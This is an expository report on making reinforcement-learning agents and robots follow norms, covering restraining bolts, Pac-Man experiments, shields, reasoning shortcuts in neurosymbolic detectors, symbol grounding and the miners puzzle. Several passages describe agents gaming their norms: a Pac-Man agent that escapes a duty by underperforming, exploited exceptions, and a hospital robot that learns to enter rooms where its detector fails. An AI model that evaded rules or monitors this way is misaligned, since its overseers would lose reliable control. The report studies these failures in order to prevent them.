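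They call a policy maximally compliant if no other policy does better on any norm from any state, and they prove that such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of every norm. This follows because each violation scores −1, so maximising the discounted score minimises the discounted count. Discounting weakens the guarantee because later violations count for less. If each step of delay takes off 10%, two violations ten steps from now count as 0.7, which is less than one violation now. The policy may therefore postpone violations even when it could commit fewer in total.

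If norms conflict, there may be no maximally compliant policy, so the method applies the norms in order of rank. It takes the policies that are best for the top norm, keeps those of them that are best for the next norm, and continues down the ranking, which always leaves at least one policy.

To train an agent with ordinary methods, the engineer still needs penalties that produce this policy. An algorithm first computes the policies that are optimal for some combination of penalties. It then picks the one that the ranking requires and finds the smallest penalties that make it optimal. In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset, and this norm ranked above avoiding dangerous areas. The penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the size of a penalty is a poor guide to how much a norm matters. The market norm probably needed a smaller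 penalty because the game already rewards the merchant for selling at the market.

The calculation takes a lot of time and memory because the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each new norm multiplies that number of states by the size of its automaton. For these two norms on a small map, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. One benefit is that an engineer can suspend a norm without retraining the agent. Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a permission to take wood that came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree and took wood from the second.

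### The car that stays in the garage

More basically, a strict ranking can stop an agent from doing its task. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Driving always carries some risk of a collision, while staying in the garage carries none. A strict ranking compares the two policies on collisions first, so staying in the garage ranks higher however small the risk is, and the car never takes anyone anywhere. Neufeld and colleagues give this example in their 2026 work on Pac-Man and conclude that priorities need some margin for error.

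They stop calculating penalties and search for them. They train agents with many different combinations of penalties, watch how each agent behaves, and give it a score:

score = reward ÷ highest possible reward + the sum over all norms of b^w × (1 − violations ÷ most possible violations)

Here w is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and b controls how much more each rank counts than the one below. A very large b restores the strict ranking. They used b = 10.

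A constructed example with the car shows that choosing b means choosing an acceptable level of risk. Suppose the only norm is "no collisions", with rank 1, and the chance of a collision on a trip is p. A trip earns the full reward and staying at home earns none. Driving then scores 1 + b(1 − p) and staying scores b, so driving scores higher if p is below 1/b. With b = 10, the search would rank a car that drives above one that stays at home even at a 9% risk of collision. To limit the risk to one in a million, b has to be a million.

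### The Pac-Man experiments

The earlier methods store a value for every combination of state and action, which is impossible in a game as large as Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues therefore combined restraining bolts with two standard neural network methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of each action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

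The maze has 55 food pellets, two ghosts, and two power pellets that make the ghosts edible for a while. Each ghost is worth 200 points. The researchers built six sets of norms from four rules:

- Vegan: do not eat ghosts.
- Blue exception: eating the blue ghost is permitted.
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- Pause: after eating a ghost, stand still for one turn. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

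The table gives results for agents that received a list of 83 game features, such as the ghosts' positions. Each row shows the method the researchers had selected for that set in earlier trials. The results are averages over 20 trained agents, each of which played 10,000 games.

| Norms | Method | Violations per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | Vegan 3.71, hungry 0.65 | 84% |
| Vegan | DQN | Vegan 0.0089 | 93% |
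| Vegan, blue exception | DQN | Vegan 0.053 | 90% |
| Hungry | PPO | Hungry 0.056 | 83% |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | Hungry 0.036, vegan 1.03 | 82% |
| Hungry, vegan, blue exception | DQN | Hungry 0.17, vegan 0.21 | 89% |
| Hungry, vegan, pause | PPO | Hungry 0.033, vegan 1.10, pause 0.003 | 90% |

The vegan DQN agent ate about one ghost in every 110 games. Its average score fell from 1,490 to 869, but the rule itself accounts for most of the drop, since a player can eat up to four ghosts for a total of 800 points. An earlier agent with a normative supervisor averaged 2 to 4 violations per 100 games, in a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid.

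"Hungry" and "vegan" conflict, and "hungry" has priority, so an ideal agent eats exactly one ghost. PPO came close, eating more than one in only 5.6% of games. DQN did badly on the same norms, breaking "hungry" in 41% of games and winning only 18%. It also ate fewer than one ghost per ten games, so in about half of its games it neither ate a ghost nor broke "hungry". In those games, its score must never have reached 100, the deadline for eating a ghost. When a deadline depends on the agent's own success, the agent can avoid the duty by doing poorly, which it could not do if the deadline were a fixed time.

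The agents rarely violated the contrary-to-duty obligation to pause after eating a ghost. The PPO agent ate about one ghost per game and failed to pause about three times in a thousand games. A DQN agent with the same norms never failed to pause.

The researchers also trained DQN agents on images of the screen. These agents broke the vegan norm 0.0009 times per game. With the blue exception, they ate a forbidden ghost 0.10 times per game, about twice as often as the agents trained on features. The ghosts turn very pale when they become edible, which makes orange and blue hard to tell apart. Agents trained with only the "hungry" norm broke it in 14% of games. Training failed on the norm sets that combine "hungry" with "vegan", which Neufeld and colleagues attribute to the delay between not eating a ghost and being penalized for it.

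In the image runs, the automata received the true labels rather than the screen image, so the penalties during training were always for the right ghost. The agent still had to tell the ghosts apart to avoid a penalty. Its trouble with the pale ghosts shows that an agent can break a norm through poor perception even after training on perfect labels.

Whether the trained agent still needs labels depends on the type of norm. After each violation of a punctual norm such as "vegan", the automaton returns to its initial state. Its state therefore gives the agent no information, and the agent could play without labels after training. R1 is of this type, so a robot trained this way would need the label "treatment" only during training and would then rely on whatever its network had learned to recognise. With "hungry", the automaton's state records whether Pac-Man has eaten, so the agent also needs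 correct labels during play. Neufeld and colleagues expect a noisy labelling function to cause undeserved and missed penalties, slower learning and worse policies.

### Shields

Penalties discourage violations but don't prevent them, and an agent has to commit some violations to learn the penalties. A shield blocks actions, as the supervisor's filter does, but it also takes into account what they could lead to later. Neufeld explains that a program uses a safety requirement in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment to compute in advance which actions could lead to an unsafe state. Some shields allow actions that have a small probability of leading to one. A shield could keep the self-driving car off the one-way road, because every way of continuing from there breaks a rule.

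However, a shield needs a model of the environment, and it inherits temporal logic's difficulties with contrary-to-duty obligations. It also assumes that every state has a safe action. A robot already in a treatment room has no safe action under R1, and R2 is meant for that situation.

### Learning obligations from demonstrations

All these methods start from written norms. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little instead had an agent infer its norms by watching demonstrators, assuming that they follow the norms. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats all of those as permitted. It treats any action it has not seen as forbidden. The agent then learns its task using only obligatory and permitted actions, so the inferred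 norms work like a shield.

The agent was tested in a simulated supermarket, where it had to find the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 squares where it had to make a decision. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training and broke no norms, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 rounds of practice to do well. By comparing two full shopping trips, the agent also inferred the more general duties of getting a basket, putting food in it, paying and leaving.

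These "obligations" may just be habits. If every porter in a hospital walked on the left of the corridor, the robot would treat walking on the left as obligatory. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the agent takes to be obligatory may only be the best one, and that an action it never saw may be inefficient rather than wrong. The demonstrators were also trained agents that had been penalized for breaking a list of hand-written norms, so the experiment does not show that the method works without such a list. Finally, every action in the simulation succeeds. If a real robot's action failed and left it in an unfamiliar state, the method would forbid every action there.

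### Norm avoidance

A learning agent can exploit exceptions to its norms. R3 lets the robot in the constructed example enter a room during a treatment if it is carrying an emergency drug. A robot that is rewarded more for fast deliveries could pick up an emergency drug that nobody has ordered and take a short cut through treatment rooms. It would break no rule, and a restraining bolt would cancel the penalty for entering each time.

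Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. On his definition, an agent avoids a norm if an exception has switched the norm off, the agent then acts against it, and the agent has no excuse. He allows two excuses:

- Something other than the agent switched the norm off, and the agent can't reach its goal in a way that complies with the norm.
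- The agent switched the norm off while pursuing one of its goals in a fully compliant way, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal that would have left the norm in force.

Alcaraz's definition, as worded, requires the agent to have both excuses. His test cases accept either one, and he must intend this, because someone else switches the norm off in the first excuse and the agent does so in the second. He holds an agent responsible for switching a norm off if another available action would have made the norm less likely to be switched off.

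Alcaraz tested three remedies in six small environments. In one, a tram may break the speed limit only if it is late, so it waits at a stop to collect more passengers until it is late, and then speeds. In another, a car may drive on the pavement only if something is blocking the road. Alcaraz accepts this if there is no other route, but otherwise expects the car to take a detour. The policy with the highest reward behaved correctly in only one of the six.

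Each remedy ranks the agent's aims strictly. The simplest puts avoiding violations first, then complying with norms that the agent itself switched off, then reward. It produced the correct behaviour in four of the six environments, but in another the car still drove on the pavement when a detour existed. Adding goals reached and general compliance ahead of reward solved that case and brought the total to five. The last remedy also excuses an agent that switched off a norm while following a compliant path to another goal, and it succeeded in all six. In the sixth environment, an agent gives some of its energy to its neighbours and may only then buy more from the national grid.

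Alcaraz built these environments to represent the cases in his definition, and they are all deterministic. In an environment with random outcomes, a strict ranking could leave the agent in the garage again, so he suggests a tolerance margin. Of the three remedies, only the simplest needs no list of the agent's goals, and none covers two agents that switch off each other's norms. R3 can be repaired more easily by permitting entry only to the room that ordered the drug.

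An agent can also learn to evade a norm by exploiting a learned detector's errors, without using an exception. Suppose the detector supplies the labels during the hospital robot's training and tends to miss a treatment when the robot approaches along the wall, where a curtain hides the bed. The robot receives a penalty only when the detector reports a treatment, so approaching along the wall earns more reward. The robot would then learn to enter treatment rooms from the side where the detector fails, and the automaton for R1 would record no violation.

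## Tying the words of a rule to what a network detects

If a curtain hides the bed and a robot enters the room during a treatment, the robot has failed to see the treatment. If it has a full view of a relative feeding a patient, reports no treatment, and enters, whether it made a mistake depends on what the hospital means by "treatment".

### From sensor to norm in three steps

In the constructed example, the robot needs three steps to get from its camera to a decision under R1:

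- Detecting: a nurse is standing at an occupied bed with her hands on the patient's arm.
- Counting: in this hospital, that counts as treating a patient.
- Applying: a treatment is under way and the robot has no emergency drug, so it must stay out.

The counting step relies on a constitutive norm, which the philosopher John Searle gave the form "X counts as Y in context C". He contrasted such rules with regulative ones, which govern behaviour that would exist anyway. Certain pieces of paper count as money, for example, and without rules of this kind there would be no money. In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave "counts as" a logic in which every such rule belongs to an institution. A hospital's billing office might count taking a pulse as treatment while the ward does not, so whoever writes R1 has to specify whose rule applies.

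Defeasible logic can hold these norms alongside the others. With C for "counts as", the ward's definition might be:

- c1: staff, touching ⇒C treatment
- c2: staff, touching, pulse ⇒C ¬treatment
- c2 > c1

Separating the steps tells an engineer what to repair:

| What went wrong | Step | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A curtain hid the nurse | Detecting | Move the camera or add training images |
| The robot saw a relative feeding a patient, and no definition covers feeding | Counting | The hospital decides and adds a rule |
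| "Treatment" was among the facts, no drug was on board, and the robot entered | Applying | Correct the rules or the planner |

Many detectors combine detecting what an image shows with deciding whether it counts as treatment. Annotators label whole images "treatment" or "no treatment", and the network learns to reproduce those labels. When it errs, nobody can tell whether it missed the nurse's hands or misjudged what they were doing. Separating the two steps takes more work because "staff", "touching" and "pulse" each need a detector. Each detector also makes its own mistakes.

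*Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (2026) keeps the steps separate for traffic, computing predicates such as "overtakes" and "yields to" with written rules and fixed thresholds. For example, one car overtakes another when a manoeuvre takes it from behind the other car to ahead of it. Because this definition is written down, readers can check it and dispute it.

Written definitions can also be wrong. De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman, in *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, turn camera images into statements such as "robot inside restricted zone" and check them against 14 explicit constraints. The robot counts as inside a zone when the area where their outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, exceeds a threshold. But if the robot covers 1,000 pixels and lies wholly inside a zone of 50,000, the result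 is only 0.02, so the robot might not count as inside. Dividing the overlap by the robot's own area instead would fix this. Their experiments give little evidence that the constraints prevent violations, because a planner that used them kept further from restricted zones than one that didn't, but both had a violation rate of 11.8%.

### When the training labels settle the meaning

Definition c1 explains "treatment" using the words "staff" and "touching", which also need explaining. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every entry leads to more symbols. He argued that some symbols must connect directly to categories the system picks out with its senses, and suggested neural networks as a way to learn those categories.

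Networks can learn a category from labelled examples when people agree on the labels. For some words people don't agree, and collecting more examples doesn't help. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for the way definitions always leave some possible cases undecided. For example, he asked what we should say of a cat that grows to a gigantic size. He distinguished open texture from vagueness, which a stricter rule can remove. A hospital can settle how near the bed a nurse must stand by choosing one metre, but it can't list every procedure that anyone will ever invent.

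The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but the word does not settle whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars count, so a judge must choose. Lon Fuller replied that even clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose veterans mount a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the rule was hardly meant to keep it out.

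Suppose the hospital's training set contains 400 images of relatives feeding patients. Three annotators vote on whether feeding is treatment, two say it isn't, and the robot learns to enter at mealtimes. The annotators have made the choice that Hart left to a judge, and the hospital may never find out. A high test score wouldn't reveal it if the same people labelled the test images.

Annotators can be inconsistent even about simple things. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports an audit of BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with labels for 21 concepts. The audit looked for logical relations between the concepts that held reliably in the labels, and found none. A simplified version with six concepts was more consistent. Its rule requires the car to stop for a red light, a pedestrian, a rider or a vehicle ahead,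 and also when there is neither a green light nor a clear path. That rule matched the data set's "stop" labels 97.1% of the time.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Labelling concepts is expensive, so engineers often try to train networks without concept labels. In a typical neurosymbolic system, a network detects which concepts (predicates, in this report's terms) are present, and fixed logical rules derive a decision from them. Training compares only the decision with the right answer, in the hope that the rules will make the network learn the intended concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network can instead learn a reasoning shortcut, where its decisions are accurate and obey the rules but its concepts mean the wrong things.

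Their main example is a car that must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network has swapped the two, and engineers then install it in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

| In the road | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go, correct | Go, correct |
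| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop, correct | Stop, wrong |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop, correct | Go, wrong |
| Both | Both | Stop, correct | Stop, correct |

The ordinary rule gives the right decision in every row, so training never corrects the swap. In an emergency, the ambulance waits when the crossing is empty and drives when a pedestrian is on it.

Under the ordinary rule, three of the four situations call for "stop". In each of them, the network can report any of the three and still stop, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, a decision that follows from M combinations of concepts multiplies the count by M^M. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and there are 7^7 − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. The six-concept rule matches 97.1% of the "stop" labels, but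 here too, a network can satisfy the rule without distinguishing red lights, pedestrians, riders and vehicles ahead.

Deontic rules have many exceptions, and exceptions expose these confusions. Suppose the constructed hospital trains its detector on records of which rooms porters entered on ordinary deliveries. Porters stayed out of both treatment rooms and isolation rooms, so a detector that swaps "treatment" and "isolation" still fits the records. R3 lets a robot with an emergency drug enter during a treatment, but another rule keeps it out of isolation rooms whatever it carries. On its first emergency delivery, a robot using the swapped detector would enter any isolation room it came to and stay out of the room of the patient who needs the drug.

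Training on the exceptions helps for the same reason. If the car learns from ordinary trips and emergencies together, "pedestrian" and "pedestrian and red light" are the only two combinations that still call for the same decision as each other in both situations. That leaves 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 shortcuts, and the network doesn't mistake a lone pedestrian for a lone red light in any of them.

A network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if P then Q" by never reporting P, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out. R1 has this form, so a detector that learned only to avoid recorded violations of R1 could succeed by never reporting a treatment.

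Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four conditions:

- The rules allow several combinations of concepts to lead to the same decision.
- The training data leaves out some combinations.
- Training rewards correct decisions without checking the concepts.
- The network is flexible enough to learn the wrong mapping.

Collecting more data changes only the second condition. A robot could observe every combination of pedestrians and red lights and still swap them.

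### How common shortcuts are and what removes them

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) measured how often shortcuts occur when the data includes every combination. For each of three methods, the researchers collected 30 models that made nearly perfect decisions. Between 83% and 100% of the models learned a shortcut when the task was to add two handwritten digits, and all of them did when the task was to say whether the sum of three bits was odd or even. None learned a shortcut when the network had to process each digit or bit separately, but a street scene is harder to divide into separate inputs.

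On the dashcam images, one method had an F1 score of 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 100.) Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Shortcuts do not account for all of the 60 points missing from the first concept score, since a network trained on the concept labels alone reached only 60.3. Some concepts are hard to see, and the annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent for many left turns.

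The main remedies all have costs, as Marconato and colleagues describe:

| Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Label the concepts in training images | May require every combination, and each new yes-or-no concept doubles the number |
| Train on several tasks that share concepts | Needs labels for each task, and a poor choice of tasks leaves shortcuts |
| Add rules, such as "never red and green together" | Needs expertise, and some rules leave nothing to add |
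| Make the network redraw the image from its concepts | Doesn't prevent swaps, and is hard for street scenes |
| Process each object separately | Needs the outline of each object |

They list ten remedies altogether. Researchers had tested four of them on the dashcam images, and none of the four removed every shortcut.

One of those four needs few labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give the network a few labelled examples of each concept, and it classifies new images by their similarity to these. With one labelled image per digit, the concept score of a standard system rose from 4% to 96%. On the dashcam images, with 126 of them labelled, it rose only from 8% to 16%, which was less than the variation between runs. In a task with coloured shapes, the score fell from 94% to 42% when two concepts had no labelled examples. So a hospital that labels examples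 of "treatment" but none of "isolation" can't rely on this method to teach the network "isolation".

Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, present a program that checks whether a set of rules permits only the intended meanings. In their first example, a network's four outputs should stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require the first and last to add up to 3 and the middle two to do the same. Eight assignments that give each output a different digit satisfy these rules. Fixing the digit of one output leaves two. (They give four, which is the count if outputs may share a digit.) They also prove that if rules are free of shortcuts, swapping two meanings never turns one valid assignment into another, but rules that pass this test can still have shortcuts.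 The general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their theory mostly assumes that outputs and meanings match one to one, but *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) finds that this does not hold for the driving benchmarks.

If some shortcuts remain, the detector can at least report uncertainty about the concepts they affect. One method trains five to ten networks, pushes them towards different shortcuts, and averages their outputs. The networks agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights. According to *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), most neurosymbolic systems can't express this uncertainty because they treat the concepts in an image as independent. Suppose a system has determined that the road contains either a pedestrian or a red light, but not which. If it gives each an independent probability of 50%,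 it also gives a 25% probability to neither being there, in which case the car may go. For the hospital robot, disagreement between networks could produce the "undecided" report that keeps it out of a room when the rules forbid entry by default.

### Robots that learn who owns what

A camera can detect clues to ownership, but not ownership itself. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that combines learned guesses about owners with explicit prohibitions such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any". If the robot estimates a 75% probability that a wallet belongs to somebody, the prohibition on throwing it away has a strength of 0.75. The robot obeys the prohibition if its strength exceeds a threshold the user sets.

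In a demonstration, the robot was about to throw away a red object when a person said "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot concluded that the person owns the object, that it must not throw this object away, and that a general norm protects that person's things. It guesses who owns other objects from their position, their colour and who last handled them. In simulations with 20 blocks and three people, about 90% of these guesses were right.

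The robot can also learn the prohibitions from examples. When it knew the owners for certain and received a ruling on every object, its learned rules classified 99.5% of actions correctly. Accuracy fell to 88.9% when it was only 40% to 80% sure of the owners. Assuming that every action is allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time.

The robot also uses its rules to infer facts from instructions. Suppose someone tells it not to throw an object away, and its only rule against throwing things away covers objects that somebody owns. If there is one possible owner, Bayes' rule raises the probability of ownership to 1. If the real reason was that the object is dangerous in a bin, the incomplete rules have given the robot a false belief. To limit this, Tan and colleagues make the robot search for new rules when more than 10% of the instructions it has received conflict with its current ones.

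Later in the demonstration, a second person claimed exclusive ownership of an object that the robot had attributed to the first, and the robot threw it away on request. The robot needed a constitutive norm about whose claims establish ownership, and better vision would not have helped.

### Vision-language models as detectors

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, let an engineer ask about a predicate in ordinary words. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested one on synthetic driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no object labels each. Further training on the labels raised its concept accuracy from 0% to 37.33%, or to 31.92% on images unlike the training set. An image presumably counts as correct only if all 21 labels are, since even guessing would get some labels right. If so, and if errors are independent, 37% corresponds to about 95% accuracy per label. Training the model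 to choose actions directly worked less well, because it did not learn the traffic rules well from examples. This favours using the model to detect predicates and stating the rules explicitly.

Marconato and colleagues expect training models on huge numbers of captioned images to prevent some shortcuts, since the captions act as rough concept labels. But they also cite studies from 2025 in which models trained this way missed basic visual concepts. If engineers use such a model's answers as training labels for a smaller detector, they pass its mistakes on to the detector.

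Improving the model won't settle whether this hospital counts feeding as treatment. Without a definition, the model will probably follow common usage. The engineer can put the ward's definition in the prompt, where staff can read it as a constitutive norm, and then test whether the model follows it on borderline images.

Another approach defines predicates without using words. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines them on the internal numbers of a pretrained network, so that a monitor can check temporal rules against those numbers. Engineers can set a predicate's threshold for the best overall agreement with the truth or to catch more of the real cases. A prohibition such as R1 needs the second setting, because a missed treatment is worse than a wasted trip. The method works only if the network's numbers separate the relevant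 concepts, and people can't fully interpret the resulting predicates.

### Whether grounding is separate from the logic

Neufeld and colleagues assumed correct labels so that they could study compliance by itself, and there is a good case for doing so. An engineer can test R1 to R3 for paradoxes, or amend them, without knowing which camera the robot uses. Shortcuts also don't reduce the accuracy of decisions or their consistency with the rules, so an operator who only wants correct decisions in familiar conditions may never notice one.

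The opposing view is that R1 has no definite meaning until something connects "treatment" to the world. If we swap "treatment" and "isolation" throughout the hospital's rules, every derivation remains valid. The logic fixes how the two words relate to the other words in the rules, but not which rooms they refer to.

Which view is right depends on how the detector gets its meaning. If people label examples or write definitions independently of the rules, engineers can test the detector separately, and the division of labour works. If engineers use the rules to train the detector, that division fails because editing a rule changes what the detector learns. When a rule uses open-textured words, choosing the labels is part of writing the rule, so whoever has authority over the rule should choose the labels.

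The logic also determines how finely the detector must distinguish predicates. A robot can safely confuse two predicates as long as every rule treats them alike. Anyone who adds an exception should therefore retest the detector on the predicates that the rules now treat differently.

### Sorting predicates by how well they can be checked

The predicates in a rule differ widely in how easily anyone can check them. This table runs from the easiest to the hardest:

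| Kind | Examples | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Emergency drug on board, room under an isolation order | Compare with the pharmacy's or ward's records |
| Measured | Inside the room, faster than 0.5 metres per second | Use a second instrument |
| Visible | Person in the bed, red light | Use fresh images with independent labels, including unusual combinations |
| Defined | Treatment, overtaking | Test each component, then ask staff to review the definition |
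| Conferred without a record | Owned by someone | Ask whoever has the authority to say |
| Evaluative | Reckless, distressed | Ask several people and expect disagreement |

A rule's author can often replace a predicate with one that is easier to check. The hospital could give nurses a switch that lights a "treatment" sign on the door. Pressing it would count as declaring a treatment, so the robot would only have to read a signal. Nurses will sometimes forget to press it, so the robot should stay out if the sign is lit or the detector reports a treatment.

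The formal version of the driving rules left "reckless" undefined, and there is no such switch for it. Whoever writes the specification can replace the word with measurable limits on speed and distance, which will allow some reckless driving and forbid some safe driving, or can leave the judgement to a person.

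## Deciding whether duty follows the facts or the agent's information

Even after a hospital has defined "treatment" and trained a good detector for it, R1 is still ambiguous. Suppose the detector in the constructed example reports a clear room and the robot enters without an emergency drug, while a nurse is changing a dressing behind a curtain. The robot has disturbed a patient, but it acted correctly on the information it had. Whether it broke R1 depends on which of these rules the hospital meant:

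- The fact reading: do not enter when a treatment is under way.
- The belief reading: do not enter when the robot believes that a treatment is under way. ("Believes" here means only that the detector has reported one.)
- The risk reading: do not enter when the probability of a treatment is too high.

Philosophers distinguish the objective ought, what an agent ought to do given all the facts, from the subjective ought, what it ought to do given its information. R1 is an objective ought on the fact reading and a subjective ought on the other two readings.

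The readings often disagree. Out of 1,000 rooms, 200 have a treatment under way. The detector misses 10 of these and raises 80 false alarms in the other 800. A robot that enters exactly when there is no alarm makes 730 entries. It violates R1 ten times on the fact reading and never on the belief reading. A robot that enters despite a false alarm violates R1 on the belief reading but, by luck, obeys it on the fact reading.

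| Reading | Who is at fault if the robot enters during a missed treatment | How to test compliance | What an engineer can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The system as a whole, including the detector | Send someone to look in the rooms | At best, a low rate of violations |
| Belief | Nobody, if the planner followed the detector | Compare the log of reports with the log of entries | That the planner never enters against a report |
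| Risk | Whoever misjudged the probability or set the limit too high | Check over many entries that the probabilities match how often treatments occur | A limit on the share of entries that are wrongful, if the probabilities are right |

A model checker's proof about the controller covers only the belief reading.

### The miners puzzle

A puzzle about miners shows that an uncertain agent should not always do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) takes the puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who credits a 1980 book by Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

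| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | All saved | All drown |
| Block B | All drown | All saved |
| Block neither | One drowns | One drowns |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, because this saves nine miners for certain. But four plausible steps lead to a different conclusion:

1. The miners are in A or in B. If they are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B.
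2. Suppose they are in A. Then the rescuers ought to block A, so they ought to block A or they ought to block B.
3. Suppose they are in B. Then the rescuers ought to block B, so again they ought to block A or they ought to block B.
4. Either way, they ought to block A or they ought to block B.

The constructed robot can face the same problem. Suppose it can leave a parcel in room 12, in room 14 or at the nurses' station, and exactly one of the two rooms has a treatment under way. Delivering to the free room is best, and the station is nearly as good. If the robot can't tell which room is free, it should go to the station, although it knows that this is not the best choice given the facts. A planner that picked the action most likely to be objectively best would never send it there.

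Kolodny and MacFarlane use the puzzle against the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought we may say that we ought to do something if it is probably the best action. They add the example of a driver at a blind crossing on a country road. There is almost certainly no car coming, so speeding through is almost certainly best given the facts, but the driver still ought to slow down. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, the outcomes could have the same ranking and probabilities, and the driver could reasonably speed. So what an uncertain agent ought to do also depends on how much worse one outcome is than another. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) likewise argues that an "ought" depends on both the likelihood and the desirability of the outcomes.

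A purely subjective "ought" would also solve the puzzle, because the second and third sentences of step 1 would no longer both be true. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that it cannot account for advice. Someone who knows that the miners are in A and says "No, you ought to block A" is disagreeing with the rescuers, but a subjective "ought" would turn this advice into a mistake about what the rescuers know.

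### Four ways to stop the derivation

**Two senses of "ought".** The rescuers subjectively ought to block neither shaft, and objectively they ought to block whichever one the miners are in, and these statements are compatible. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that the adviser and the rescuers would then be talking past each other, and that two senses aren't enough. Suppose another adviser doesn't know where the miners are but can see that, if both shafts stay open, a wall will collapse and send all the water into B. Blocking A would then be the safe choice that loses one miner. "You ought to block A" is good advice, but it follows neither from all the facts nor from what the rescuers know, so it needs a third sense. Frank Jackson called the result an "annoying profusion of oughts". This is a serious objection to a theory of the English word, but much less of a problem for a specification, which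 can state whose information counts.

A wide-scope reading puts the "ought" outside the conditional, as in O(in A → block A), and steps 2 and 3 then fail. But the paradox returns in standard deontic logic if the ideal worlds must all be compatible with what the rescuers know. In each of these worlds, the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in. They therefore block a shaft in every ideal world, which means they ought to block one.

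**Dyadic obligation.** With O(block A | in A) and O(block B | in B), steps 2 and 3 fail as well. This works only if the ranking of worlds can change with the available information, and in Hansson's logic the ranking is fixed. If it ranks worlds by the number of survivors, the best worlds are those where everyone survives, and in each of them someone has blocked a shaft. The ranking used to decide what the robot should do after a wrongful entry can therefore produce bad obligations under uncertainty. Kolodny and MacFarlane also doubt that "if … ought" is a single idiom, since every known language seems to build it from separate words for "if" and "ought", but an engineer can ignore this.

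**Giving up modus ponens.** Modus ponens is the rule that q follows from "if p, then q" and p. Kolodny and MacFarlane give it up and evaluate every "ought" relative to a body of information. The word "if" temporarily adds its condition to that information, so "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true. But the miners can be in A without anyone knowing it, so the duty to block A does not follow from their being there. Kolodny and MacFarlane point to an older counterexample by Vann McGee, set just before the US election of 1980. It was true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because he was the only other Republican running. A Republican did win. But it was false that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because the Democrat Jimmy Carter was far ahead of Anderson. Caso (2025), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, agrees that modus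 ponens fails but uses a more conventional theory of meaning to show it.

For obligations, giving up modus ponens amounts to restricting factual detachment, which many rule engines already do. They apply a rule only when its condition is among their recorded facts, whatever else is true in the world. A general theorem prover that reasons by cases, as in steps 2 and 3, could still derive the bad conclusion.

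A robot can be wrong to act on an objective duty that it knows about for certain, if it doesn't know which specific action fulfils that duty. Muñoz and Spencer show this in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*. If the rescuers objectively ought to block A, they objectively ought to block a shaft, because blocking A is a way of blocking a shaft. The same holds for B. So they know for certain that they objectively ought to block a shaft, yet they subjectively ought not to. The step from blocking A to blocking a shaft looks like the inference in Ross's paradox, but Muñoz and Spencer argue that it is sound here, since an omniscient adviser would tell the rescuers to block a shaft.

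### Duties that depend on knowledge

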